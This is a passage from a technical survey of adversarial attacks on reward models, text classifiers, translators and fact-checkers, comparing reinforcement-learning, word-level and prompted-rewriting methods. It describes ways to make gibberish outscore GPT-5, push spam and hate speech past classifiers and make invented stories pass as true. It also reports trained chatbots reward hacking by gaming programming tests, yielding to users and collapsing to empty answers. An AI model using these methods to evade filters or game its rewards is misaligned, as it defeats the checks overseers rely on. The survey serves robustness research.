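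Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full version succeeded 92.9 percent of the time in this comparison. The rate fell to 73.3 percent without the final filter, to 16.4 percent with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

They then attacked three reward models that were among the best at the time. Four people compared about 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which attack had produced them. The language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B also judged pairs of answers. The percentages show how often each judge considered the victim's preferred answer worse.

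| Victim | Example of what it overrated | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | TextFooler, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

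Bukharin and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of over 80 percent, which slightly overstates the human-rated result for the third model. For the second model, people confirmed 83 percent of the attacks and Llama 405B only 24 percent. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may also fool language models acting as judges. That is plausible for text with gibberish buried in the middle, so the human ratings are the better evidence despite the small sample.

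Missing punctuation is a milder fault than gibberish. An answer without punctuation can still be correct and useful, so whether its high score is a mistake depends on the quality of the answer it outscored.

Each victim model had its own weakness. When Bukharin and colleagues tested the attacks on models other than the ones they were trained against, some worked weakly on the Skywork model, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models.

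### Was the comparison fair to small edits?

Bukharin and colleagues explain that TextFooler and StyleAdv change an answer's meaning only slightly, so they rarely make the victim and the gold model disagree. They add that these methods were meant for weaker models such as BERT, not for comparing pairs of answers.

The definition of success puts TextFooler at a further disadvantage. If it replaces a few words in a good answer with synonyms and the victim's score rises sharply, the attack counts as a failure when the answer is no worse, even though this would be an ideal result for a method designed to preserve meaning. The strict test is harder still, because a few synonyms will rarely turn an ordinary answer into one of the worst. StyleAdv has the same problem, since a change of style need not make an answer worse.

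Adv-RM also had an advantage in how its best attempt was chosen. Bukharin and colleagues used both reward models to choose one of its four answers, but used only the victim's score to choose among TextFooler's versions. They generated 50 or 100 TextFooler versions per prompt (the paper gives both numbers), whereas Jin and colleagues' original TextFooler search used thousands of queries on long texts.

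The chatbot trained too long on the victim's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results, is a fairer comparison. It was also trained by reinforcement learning, but without a second reward model. It mostly wrote good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting, and only 1.3 percent of its attacks passed the strict test. Adv-RM's success therefore depends on its search for disagreement between reward models, not just on having a trained attacker.

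In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied *process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. Rephrasing a solution nearly always changed its score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they trained a small language model with GRPO to maximise the score from one of these reward models, the language model's average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, although it solved at most 4 percent of the problems.

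They then rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The model had scored 0.25 before training, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. Style had little effect on the scores of ordinary solutions, but the trained model had found a style that raised its scores. Training against another process reward model ended in mode collapse. The model wrote only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which got a perfect score because it contains no mathematical error.

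Tiwari and colleagues did not search for the rephrasings that would raise a score most, but Tamber and colleagues did run such a search. They took answers that a benchmark had marked as rejected and made small edits until the answers outscored the chosen one. Against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, random changes to letters and words succeeded for 93 percent of the rejected answers. Replacements proposed by a language model succeeded for 99 percent, after an average of 49 steps. Each step can test 256 versions, so this takes about 12,500 queries, far more than Bukharin and colleagues gave TextFooler in their comparison.

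Starting with a bad answer avoids TextFooler's problem because the edits don't have to make the answer worse, but they may make it better. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, the rejected answer complies with a request for racist material. After 195 word replacements, it ends with a statement that generating such content is illegal and not allowed. The text is garbled, but it is closer to the refusal that the reward model should prefer, so the higher score is partly justified.

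Some reward models also fail on edits that nobody has tailored to them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes pairs of answers in simple ways that should not affect which one is better. On math problems, swapping the final-answer formats of the right and wrong solutions could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95 to 73 percent. So although Bukharin and colleagues' comparison shows that a limited synonym attack seldom finds terrible answers with high scores, it does not show that reward models resist small edits.

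### Repairing the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues also used the attacker's answers for adversarial training. They paired each with an ordinary answer that the victim had scored above average, and labeled the ordinary answer as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it in the same way. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

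No person checks these labels, so some may be wrong. The human ratings suggest the problem is limited, although about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models did not produce a clearly worse answer. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs worsened the results, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacker's answers. On RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models, the repaired model scored 84.0 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the conventional one.

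They also trained chatbots on the repaired reward models. They report in the introduction that training could run three times as long before reward hacking appeared, but their detailed results for real preference data show two to three times as long. In the setup with a gold model, the best chatbot was only slightly better than with conventional training, so the main benefit was that quality declined more slowly afterwards. The full procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

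The longer training is stronger evidence of robustness than the attack's failure. The chatbot could exploit any error that raised its score, while the attacker could find only errors that the second reward model did not share. If both models overrate the same bad answer, the attacker gets little or no reward for finding it, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. They did at least train a new attacker against each repaired model, which Kassem and Saad had not done with their rewriting model. But an attack with a different starting model, a different second reward model or a longer search might still have succeeded.

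Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found shared errors. They measured how often a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed, and how often it gamed the tests in programming tasks instead of solving the tasks.

| Training | Gives in to the user | Games the tests |
|---|---|---|
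| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Conventional RLHF | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| RLHF after Adv-RM's repair | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Beigi and colleagues' method | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM's repair reduced both kinds of reward hacking but left much of each. Beigi and colleagues attribute what remained to biases in the training data. Two reward models trained on the same data share those biases, so they don't disagree about answers that exploit them. Beigi and colleagues were comparing Adv-RM with their own method, so they had an interest in the result, but their explanation fits Adv-RM's design.

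The size of the attacker's search also affects how robust a model appears. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a document retrieval model with a small search, adversarial training seemed to make it much more robust. With a larger search, the apparent benefit was considerably smaller.

### Nonsense that scores higher than GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker starts as a chatbot, so it mostly explores readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) extended the search to meaningless text. Its attacker also starts as an ordinary language model, but a fixed substitution replaces every token it writes with a different one before the victim scores the result. GRPO then trains the attacker to produce outputs that become high-scoring nonsense after the substitution. This training needs only the victim's scores, not a second reward model or a KL penalty.

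The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Malik and colleagues ranked first. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the nonsense scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They sampled eight outputs for each of 100 prompts.

| Text | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attacker before training | −18.15 | 1.125% |
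| Attacker after training | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's output, which mixed repeated programming terms with fragments of several languages, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The same method succeeded 92.9 percent of the time against a second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B.

Random tokens scored low, so the victim doesn't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning had to find particular patterns, and some of them worked only at full length. With another version of the substitution, the first 1,792 tokens of an output scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30.

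A string of unrelated fragments is obviously worse than a story, so careful human ratings are hardly needed. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a faulty reward model than Adv-RM's unpunctuated answers. It is weaker evidence about normal chatbot training, because a chatbot that starts with ordinary language would hardly ever sample such strings, and a KL penalty would discourage them. The substitution removes this obstacle by letting the attacker reach nonsense through text it already writes easily. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a defence but did not test it, so it is unknown whether Adv-RM's repairs would help.

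### Does robustness carry over between attacks?

Tamber and colleagues tested whether training against one attack protects a model against others. They studied reward models and two kinds of search model: retrievers, which find documents for a query, and rerankers, which sort those documents. All three score texts, so an attack's success can be clearly defined, for example as a rejected answer outscoring a chosen one.

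The table shows how often attacks succeeded against reward models after different kinds of adversarial training. The first three attacks edit a rejected answer. The gradient-guided one uses the model's gradients to choose replacements. The last attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a chosen answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

| Training against | Random edits | Gradient-guided edits | Language model's edits | Inserted sentence |
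|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training in the last row also includes small changes to the model's internal word representations. The edits suggested by a language model nearly always succeeded eventually, but this training raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83.

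Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against other kinds, but much less against inserted sentences. With rerankers, training against random edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1 to 23.0 percent, and training against inserted sentences made random edits slightly more successful.

Training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores helped least. Wu and colleagues had found it much more useful. For ordinary chat prompts, it roughly halved the accuracy their reward model lost to other kinds of changes, from 15.9 to 8.3 percentage points. The results are compatible because Wu and colleagues applied fixed changes, while Tamber and colleagues searched for the edits that worked best against each model.

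Neither Bukharin and colleagues nor Tamber and colleagues tested their repaired models against the other group's attacks. Tamber and colleagues also trained chatbots with both repaired and conventional reward models. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language model acting as judge preferred the chatbot trained on a repaired reward model in 46.3 percent of comparisons and the one trained on a conventional reward model in 42.6 percent. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 percent. The chatbots trained on repaired models also tended to drift less from their starting point. These results suggest that training a reward model against edits and inserted sentences gives some protection against a model that learns from its scores, though the effect on answer quality was modest.

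## Learned word edits, and rewriting without reinforcement learning

Wong, Vijayaraghavan and Roy, Roth and colleagues, and Kassem and Saad all combined reinforcement learning with whole-sentence rewriting. An attack can also use just one of these, or neither:

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes single words** | TextFooler, DeepWordBug | Agents that learn which words to change |
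| **Rewrites whole sentences** | Paraphrasing to a template (SCPN), style transfer (StyleAdv), a generator trained with the victim's gradient, prompted language models | DANCin SEQ2SEQ, the AEG, the constrained T5 paraphraser, TPRL |

Systems that use only one of the two help to show how much each contributes.

### An agent that edits word by word

In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to attack translation systems. A translation has no label to change, so they looked for edits that preserve the source sentence's meaning but make its translation much worse. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which compares a translation's word sequences with those in human reference translations.

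The agent goes through the sentence from left to right, deciding only whether to replace each token. Each replacement comes from a list of at most 12 tokens with similar embeddings. A 20-token sentence therefore requires 20 yes-or-no decisions, a far smaller problem than writing a new sentence.

The agent also gets feedback along the way. After each decision, a discriminator estimates whether the edited sentence still matches the original's reference translation. If it does, the agent earns a small reward. If the discriminator rejects every sentence in the batch, the episode ends with a penalty of 1. An agent that reaches the end also earns the relative fall in BLEU:

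r = (BLEU(y) − BLEU(y′)) / BLEU(y)

Here y is the translation of the original sentence and y′ is the translation of the edited one. A fall from 40 to 30 gives 0.25, which a weight of 10 raises to 2.5. Training alternates between the discriminator and the agent, as in a GAN.

The table shows the results for one Chinese-to-English system. People rated how well the edited sentences kept their meaning, from 0 to 5.

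| Attack | BLEU | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | – |
| Random noise, lower setting | 34.4 | 1.45 |
| Gradient search, 20% of tokens | 35.5 | 3.88 |
| Gradient search, 40% of tokens | 28.2 | 2.90 |
| Trained agent | 35.5 | 3.79 |

The agent did about as much damage as the lighter gradient search and kept the meaning about as well. Gradient search needs the victim's gradients and a reference translation for every sentence. The agent is more convenient because it needs neither after about 30 hours of training on one graphics card. However, it still needs more than access to the victim's scores, because it takes its replacement lists from the victim's embeddings.

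One source sentence was about voters who would choose the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic. Among other small changes, the agent wrote the Chinese numerals for "fifth" and "seventh" as digits. The system translated this as voters electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France". In the same sentence, gradient search replaced the president with a foreign minister. That edit changes the correct translation, just as some attacks on classifiers change the correct label. A translation that mentions a foreign minister is then correct, even though its BLEU score falls.

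### One policy for a whole collection

TextFooler attacks each text from scratch. *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) instead trains an agent on a whole collection of texts. The agent works from a list of words that affect the victim's predictions across the collection. It picks a word, one of 14 operations (such as a misspelling or a synonym) and a replacement, then applies the change to every text that contains the word and does not yet fool the victim.

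PPO maximises a reward that depends on how far the victim's confidence falls. For texts that fool the victim, the reward also rises with similarity to the original and falls with spelling errors, grammatical errors and the number of words changed. The agent may not alter names, links or email addresses, because a spam message with a broken link no longer serves its purpose. TextFooler, which had no such rule, altered 99 percent of the links in a collection of tweets.

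On texts the agent had not trained on, ReinforceBug succeeded 30 percent of the time, averaged over four tasks, compared with 22 percent for TextFooler. The results give an average lead of 7 to 8 percentage points, although Sabir and colleagues describe it as 10 percent. TextBugger, which mixes misspellings and word replacements, reached 48 percent but changed about 31 percent of the words, compared with 10 percent for ReinforceBug.

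ReinforceBug's success rate was almost the same on new texts as on its training texts, so what it learned carried over. It also took half to two-thirds as long as TextFooler. But it could make more kinds of edits than TextFooler, and Sabir and colleagues did not test an agent that chose among them at random. Its higher success rate could therefore come from the misspellings rather than from learning.

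### How much does training add to a word search?

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an untrained version of its attacker, a BERT model that suggests replacements for tokens in a text. They trained only about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters, near the output, and froze the rest. During training, the model replaces tokens at random positions, and its reward is the fall in the victim's confidence. The method is plain REINFORCE with no baseline or KL penalty, though freezing most of the model also limits how far it can drift.

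As in TextFooler, a program first deletes each token in turn to find the three that most affect the victim's answer. It then tries up to 40 of the trained model's suggestions at each of those positions until the answer changes. The number of tokens stays the same.

The attack targeted NLI models and changed only the second sentence of each pair. The table shows the models' accuracy after the attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. BERT-ATTACK is an older word-level attack that also takes its replacements from BERT.

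| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.0% (60) | 9.6% (78) | 8.3% (86) |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.7% (16) | 7.9% (19) | 7.0% (24) |
| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.7% (18) | 3.0% (14) | 2.1% (32) |
| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.0% (13) | 0.9% (15) | 0.8% (16) |

Training consistently lowered the remaining accuracy, by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points, but most of the total drop in accuracy came from the search with an untrained BERT. The query counts also exclude the queries used in training.

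Loose constraints probably explain much of the attack's strength. TextFooler accepts only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, while RL-ATTACK can use any token in BERT's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues included a term for similar meaning in the reward formula but set its weight to zero, because no setting worked consistently better than the others. In one of their examples, the full stop after "people" becomes a "g", and "peopleg" changes the victim's answer from "entailment", which is still correct, to "neutral".

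Other single-word changes would alter the correct answer. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is making music", but not "A man is making dinner". Chen and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so the share of real errors is unknown.

### Paraphrasing to a template or in a style

SCPN, the syntactic paraphraser of Iyyer and colleagues, rewrites whole sentences without using the victim's scores. It uses a template that gives only the top two levels of a sentence's grammatical structure, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. When the paraphraser worked directly from templates, it often wrote short, formulaic sentences, so Iyyer and colleagues trained a second network to expand the template into a full parse tree, which the paraphraser then follows.

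Some templates do not suit a given sentence. One template turned "You seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", but another turned it into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" A filter removes rewrites that differ too much from the original.

Iyyer and colleagues compared ten templates per sentence with the ten most probable back-translations through Czech. An attack on a sentence counted as successful if at least one paraphrase fooled the victim. Crowd workers then labeled a sample of the successful paraphrases. The last column is the product of the two figures, a rough estimate of real success.

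| Task | Method | Victim fooled | Label preserved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
| Film reviews | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% |
| Entailment | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% |
| Entailment | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% |

Varying the sentence structure roughly doubled the estimated attack success on film reviews, without any learning from the victim model. Part of the gain may come from greater variety of any kind, since the ten most probable back-translations of a sentence tend to be similar. The victim was an LSTM, which is less robust than current classifiers.

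StyleAdv works in a similar way. It rewrites a sentence in another style and keeps a version that fools the victim model. Such large changes can easily alter the content, and StyleAdv's rewrites did worst in Kassem and Saad's human evaluation. Both StyleAdv and SCPN use the victim's answers only to select among finished rewrites, so the paraphraser does not get better at fooling the victim as it rewrites more texts.

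### Training through a differentiable approximation

A generator can also learn from the victim without reinforcement learning, if the attacker has the victim's gradient. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, used the *Gumbel-softmax*, a smooth approximation of a random choice. Instead of drawing one word, the generator produces a mixture of words:

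x* = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

Here p contains the generator's word probabilities, g is random noise, and τ is a temperature that controls how close the mixture comes to a single word. The victim takes the corresponding mixture of its word embeddings as input.

Suppose the generator gives "contrived" a probability of 0.6 and "artificial" 0.4, and the noise favours "contrived" by 0.2. At τ = 0.1, the setting Xu and colleagues used, the mixture is 99.77 percent "contrived". If training raises the 0.6 to 0.601, the share rises to 99.78 percent. This small change shifts the victim's score slightly, which it would not do with an ordinary draw, so backpropagation can pass the victim's error into the generator.

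The gradient gives a separate signal for each position in the text, which REINFORCE lacks. But the attacker needs full access to the victim during training, including its embeddings, and the generator must use the victim's vocabulary. The gradient is also approximate, because it describes how the victim responds to mixtures that never occur in real text. Xu and colleagues call the attack "grey-box" because the finished generator no longer needs the victim.

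Their generator had familiar problems. The first version worked only on negative restaurant and shop reviews, lowering the victim's accuracy on them to 28.4 percent, while accuracy on positive reviews stayed at 99.8 percent. A change to the loss balanced the attack between negative and positive reviews, but two annotators then agreed that a rewrite kept its original sentiment in only 12 percent of a small sample. For 80 percent, they could not tell the sentiment.

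Xu and colleagues made two changes to fix this. They gave the generator a less extreme target, such as 60 percent "positive" instead of 100 percent, which is similar to the cap in Roth and colleagues' reward. They also switched to counter-fitted embeddings, which separate words with opposite meanings. Agreement rose to 46 percent with the first change and 64 percent with both. Labels can therefore be lost without reinforcement learning, because a generator that learns only to change the victim's answer can easily change the correct answer too.

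The final version also copies most of the original and generates new words only at the positions that matter most. This raised agreement to 68 percent but made the system close to a word-level attack. For example, in a complaint about a property company, "avoid when looking into a home" became "canceling when looking into a home".

Once trained, the generator took 0.03 seconds per text, compared with 1 second for TextFooler. TextFooler's texts were more natural and closer to the originals, but crowd workers found that the generator's texts kept their sentiment more often. These results come from mild attacks, because Xu and colleagues tuned every method to leave the victim model's accuracy between about 60 and 90 percent so that people could still understand the texts.

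### Asking a language model to rewrite

A general language model can paraphrase on request, so an attacker no longer has to train a generator. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that were also prompted language models, such as GPT-4o instructed to decide whether a message is spam. The attack needs only the predicted label and uses up to eight rounds of feedback to improve a rewrite.

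In the simpler version, one language model writes the text and receives feedback after each round on whether the text fooled the victim and stayed similar to the original. In the fuller version, a language model is first prompted to analyse why the victim gave its answer and to write new instructions for the rewriter. The table shows the success rates with GPT-4o as both attacker and victim.

| Task | Simpler version | Fuller version |
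|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| Other spam | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political statements | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| Cost per text | $0.015 | $0.070 |

The extra analysis helped a lot with text messages but little elsewhere. An older attack that used fixed kinds of changes, such as typos and synonyms, never succeeded on more than 1.15 percent of the texts.

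A language model also judged whether each rewrite was similar enough to the original, but not always reliably. With Llama-3-70B in every role, the simpler version appeared to do better than the fuller one on spam. When Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites, they found that many were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, despite their high similarity scores. The high rate for hate speech should also be treated with caution, since a hateful message toned down until a classifier accepts it may no longer be hateful.

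### Ten yes-or-no answers from a fact-checker

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on automated fact-checkers, which search for evidence about a claim and then judge it true or false. The attacker saw only the verdict and had ten queries per claim. GPT-4o rewrote the claims, and in the full version, a second GPT-4o agent revised the rewriter's instructions after each failure.

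The table shows success rates on political claims. ICL, Verifact and Perplexity use language models and web search, while ClaimBuster is an older system that matches words.

| Attack | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best word-level attack, through a surrogate | 3.90% | 2.18% | 1.16% | 26.56% |
| Rewriter alone | 20.11% | 35.92% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| Rewriter with revised instructions | 30.35% | 40.34% | 19.95% | 97.02% |
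| The same, after the defence | 10.57% | 20.77% | 10.43% | 58.28% |

The word-level attacks were tested under much harder conditions. They need confidence scores, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a *surrogate*, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar claims, and then tested the results on the real systems. The surrogate classifies a claim from its wording, without looking up evidence, so there is little reason to expect a text that fools it to fool a fact-checker too. The word-level attacks were also limited to ten queries, while TextFooler normally uses dozens or hundreds.

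Even without revised instructions, the rewriter gets up to ten attempts at the real system, so this version doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from that of direct access, contrary to what Bethany and colleagues argue. Testing rewrites made against the surrogate would isolate the effect of rewriting, as would giving the same ten queries to a word-level attack that needs only labels. The comparison between the two versions of the rewriter is fairer, and it shows that the revised instructions added 4 to 10 percentage points on the modern systems.

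The 97 percent figure for ClaimBuster also overstates the system's weakness, because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. A rewrite could succeed just by preventing the system from finding a match.

It is unclear how many successful rewrites still made the same claim. The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals and used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". "The senator reportedly took the money" can be true when "The senator took the money" is false. In that case, a fact-checker that labels the rewrite "true" has made no mistake. Two similarity measures and a GPT-4o check were supposed to catch changes in the claim. Three annotators helped set the similarity thresholds on 200 earlier pairs, but nobody rated the successful rewrites.

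The defence uses the same pattern. Before the fact-checker reads a claim, GPT-4o restates it in plain language and removes vague qualifiers. This cut the attack's success rates on the modern systems by roughly half to two-thirds. Bethany and colleagues do not report how the defence affects accuracy on ordinary claims, or whether an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

### Making lies sound true

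*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a prompted attack's effect comes from paraphrasing alone. The victim was a ModernBERT classifier that separates true personal stories from invented ones with 78 percent accuracy. Llama 3.3 and human volunteers each rewrote stories to change the classifier's label. They had up to ten attempts and saw the label and the classifier's confidence after each one.

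An invented story is still invented after rewording, so its correct label doesn't change as long as the rewrite tells the same story. Separate raters checked whether the rewrites matched short summaries of the originals. The language model's rewrites matched the summaries as well as the originals did, while Pfründer and colleagues excluded the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings.

| Rewriter | Invented story passes as true | True story passes as invented |
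|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, plain paraphrase, one attempt | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3, told to change the verdict, first attempt | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |

A plain paraphrase made more than a third of the invented stories pass as true. The instruction to change the verdict raised that share by 18 percentage points, and further attempts raised it by another 37. The last gain combines the effect of learning from feedback with the effect of having more chances.

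In the other direction, the language model almost always failed. In both directions, its rewrites became more complex and used fewer words about thinking, and both changes made the victim more likely to classify them as true. People adjusted their changes to the goal and succeeded 52 percent of the time in this harder direction. Such rewrites therefore exist, but Llama, prompted without any examples, rarely found them.

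### When is training a generator worth the cost?

Judging by these systems, reinforcement learning probably helps most when an attack does little searching for each text. RL-ATTACK tests many replacements against the victim's scores, so training the model that suggests them helped by only a few points. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's AEG writes its text without such a search, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled the drop in accuracy it caused.

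Whole-sentence rewriting makes many changes with each query. This is useful when queries are limited or the victim model returns only a label, because a word-level search needs a score to tell whether one small change has helped. However, larger changes are more likely to alter the sentence's correct label.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, come closest to directly comparing trained and untrained rewriting. They paraphrased 285 multiple-choice questions to lower the score of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, without affecting two others. Choosing among an untrained model's paraphrases lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81 to 75 percent. They then trained the paraphraser on pairs of its own outputs, one that had worked well and one that hadn't. After three rounds of this *direct preference optimization*, a simpler alternative to reinforcement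 learning, Qwen's accuracy was 71 percent. The further drop is about 11 questions, which is only weak evidence that training helps.

Prompting is usually the better choice for an outsider with limited access to the victim. One epoch of Roth and colleagues' training on film reviews took about 146,000 queries, enough for a prompted model to make ten attempts at each of 14,600 texts. Bethany and colleagues also argue that yes-or-no answers are too sparse a reward for reinforcement learning. Their other argument, that training would first need examples of successful rewrites, is less convincing because Roth and colleagues started from an ordinary paraphraser.

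Training a generator is easier to justify for people who run the victim themselves, because their queries cost little. Adversarial training can require many rewrites, and Bethany and colleagues' method cost $0.30 to $0.50 and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim. At that price, 100,000 rewrites would cost $30,000 to $50,000, while a small trained generator could write them cheaply in a few hours. Sultana and colleagues' simpler version would cost only about $1,500 for the same number, so compared with that version, the case for training a generator depends more on speed and on how well the rewrites suit the victim.

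Training may also be worthwhile where a prompted model's usual style makes the attack harder, as with the true stories. A reward based on the victim's confidence would favour whatever makes a story look invented, even if that differs from the model's usual style. Pfründer and colleagues did not try this, but their victim returned the confidence scores this training would need.

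## Whole-sentence rewriting compared with word-level edits

Trained rewriting models and word-level attacks are hard to compare because researchers have seldom tested both against the same victim model with the same checks. The rewriting models also differ in their reward functions and in how carefully researchers have examined their output.

| Generator | Victim | Reward | Check on meaning | Share of labels preserved, according to people |
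|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANCin SEQ2SEQ (2017) | Naive Bayes spam filter | Weighted sum | Similarity according to a fixed autoencoder | Not tested |
| AEG (2019) | Convolutional networks | Weighted sum | Learned matching network, plus similar spelling | 94.6% (film reviews) |
| RADAR's paraphraser (2023) | Detector of AI-written text | Detector's score | None | Not tested |
| Constrained T5 paraphraser (2024) | BERT and smaller relatives | Fall in confidence, or zero if a check fails | Five pass-or-fail checks, including one for contradiction | 59% (financial news) |
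| TPRL (2024) | BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa | Equally weighted sum | Entailment in both directions | 72% (film reviews) |

The last column can't be used to rank the generators because their human evaluations differed. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's raters saw the original beside each AEG rewrite, Kassem and Saad's instructions accepted a partial match in meaning, and the T5 paraphraser's judges had to distinguish positive financial news from neutral news. Of these researchers, only Roth and colleagues also had people judge a word-level attack that had passed the same checks, and its result was too close to the generator's to tell which did better.

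*RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial texts, calls word-level attacks the main practical threat and dismisses sentence-level attacks for their low success rates and poor similarity to the original text. Neither of the two papers it cites for this is about a generator in the table. It also lists Vijayaraghavan and Roy's system among the attacks that rely on typing errors.

*destroR* (2025) offers more direct evidence from adversarially trained classifiers of Bangla text. The word-level attacks BAE and TextFooler still succeeded 54.2 and 32.1 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for back-translation and 15.3 percent for paraphrasing. But neither rewriting method was trained on the victim classifier's scores, and in Vijayaraghavan and Roy's experiment such training roughly doubled the damage.

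### When does training pay for itself?

A word-level search spends all its queries on the text it is attacking. A trained generator spends most of its queries beforehand, so it saves queries overall only if the attacker has enough texts:

texts needed = training queries / (search queries per text − generator queries per text)

Roth and colleagues report most of the numbers needed to estimate how many queries their T5 paraphraser uses in training. In each epoch, for each of 2,972 film reviews, it generates one rewrite to learn from and 48 more to update the baselines. It also generates 48 rewrites of each of 367 validation reviews, which are used to decide when to stop training. At one query per rewrite, that is 2,972 × 49 + 367 × 48, or about 163,000 queries per epoch.

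The paper gives a maximum of 100 training epochs but not how many each run used. The estimates below assume 20 epochs (3.3 million queries) and also show the total for 100 epochs (16.3 million). The finished generator uses 48 queries per review, and its best run succeeded on 85.5 percent of reviews.

| Word-level search | Success | Queries per review | Reviews needed, 20 epochs | Reviews needed, 100 epochs |
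|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with insertions and deletions, beam search | 93.9% | 976 | 3,500 | 17,600 |
| Synonyms, genetic algorithm | 86.9% | 512 | 7,000 | 35,200 |
| Synonyms, beam search | 79.4% | 327 | 11,700 | 58,500 |
| Synonyms, greedy search (based on TextFooler) | 67.7% | 52 | 816,000 | 4.1 million |
| Language model, small beam search | 39.6% | 42 | Never | Never |

Against the strongest search, the generator would have to attack about 3,500 reviews, roughly ten times the 359 in the test set. An attacker who trained three generators and kept the best would need about 10,600. For financial news, the estimate falls to about 1,200 texts for one 20-epoch run, because the training set is smaller and the search uses more queries per text (1,331).

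The generator saves only four queries per review compared with the search based on TextFooler, which already uses few queries, so the savings alone would hardly ever justify training it. Its higher success rate would be a better reason.

Roth and colleagues use most of their training queries to calculate the baseline. Less than 2 percent of the queries in an epoch score the rewrites that the generator learns from. With RLOO and four rewrites per review, 20 epochs would take about 590,000 queries, including validation. The generator would save that many after attacking about 640 reviews, compared with the strongest search. Nobody has tested whether RLOO would train the generator equally well. An attacker could also run the five checks first and skip the query for any rewrite that fails them, since its reward is zero.

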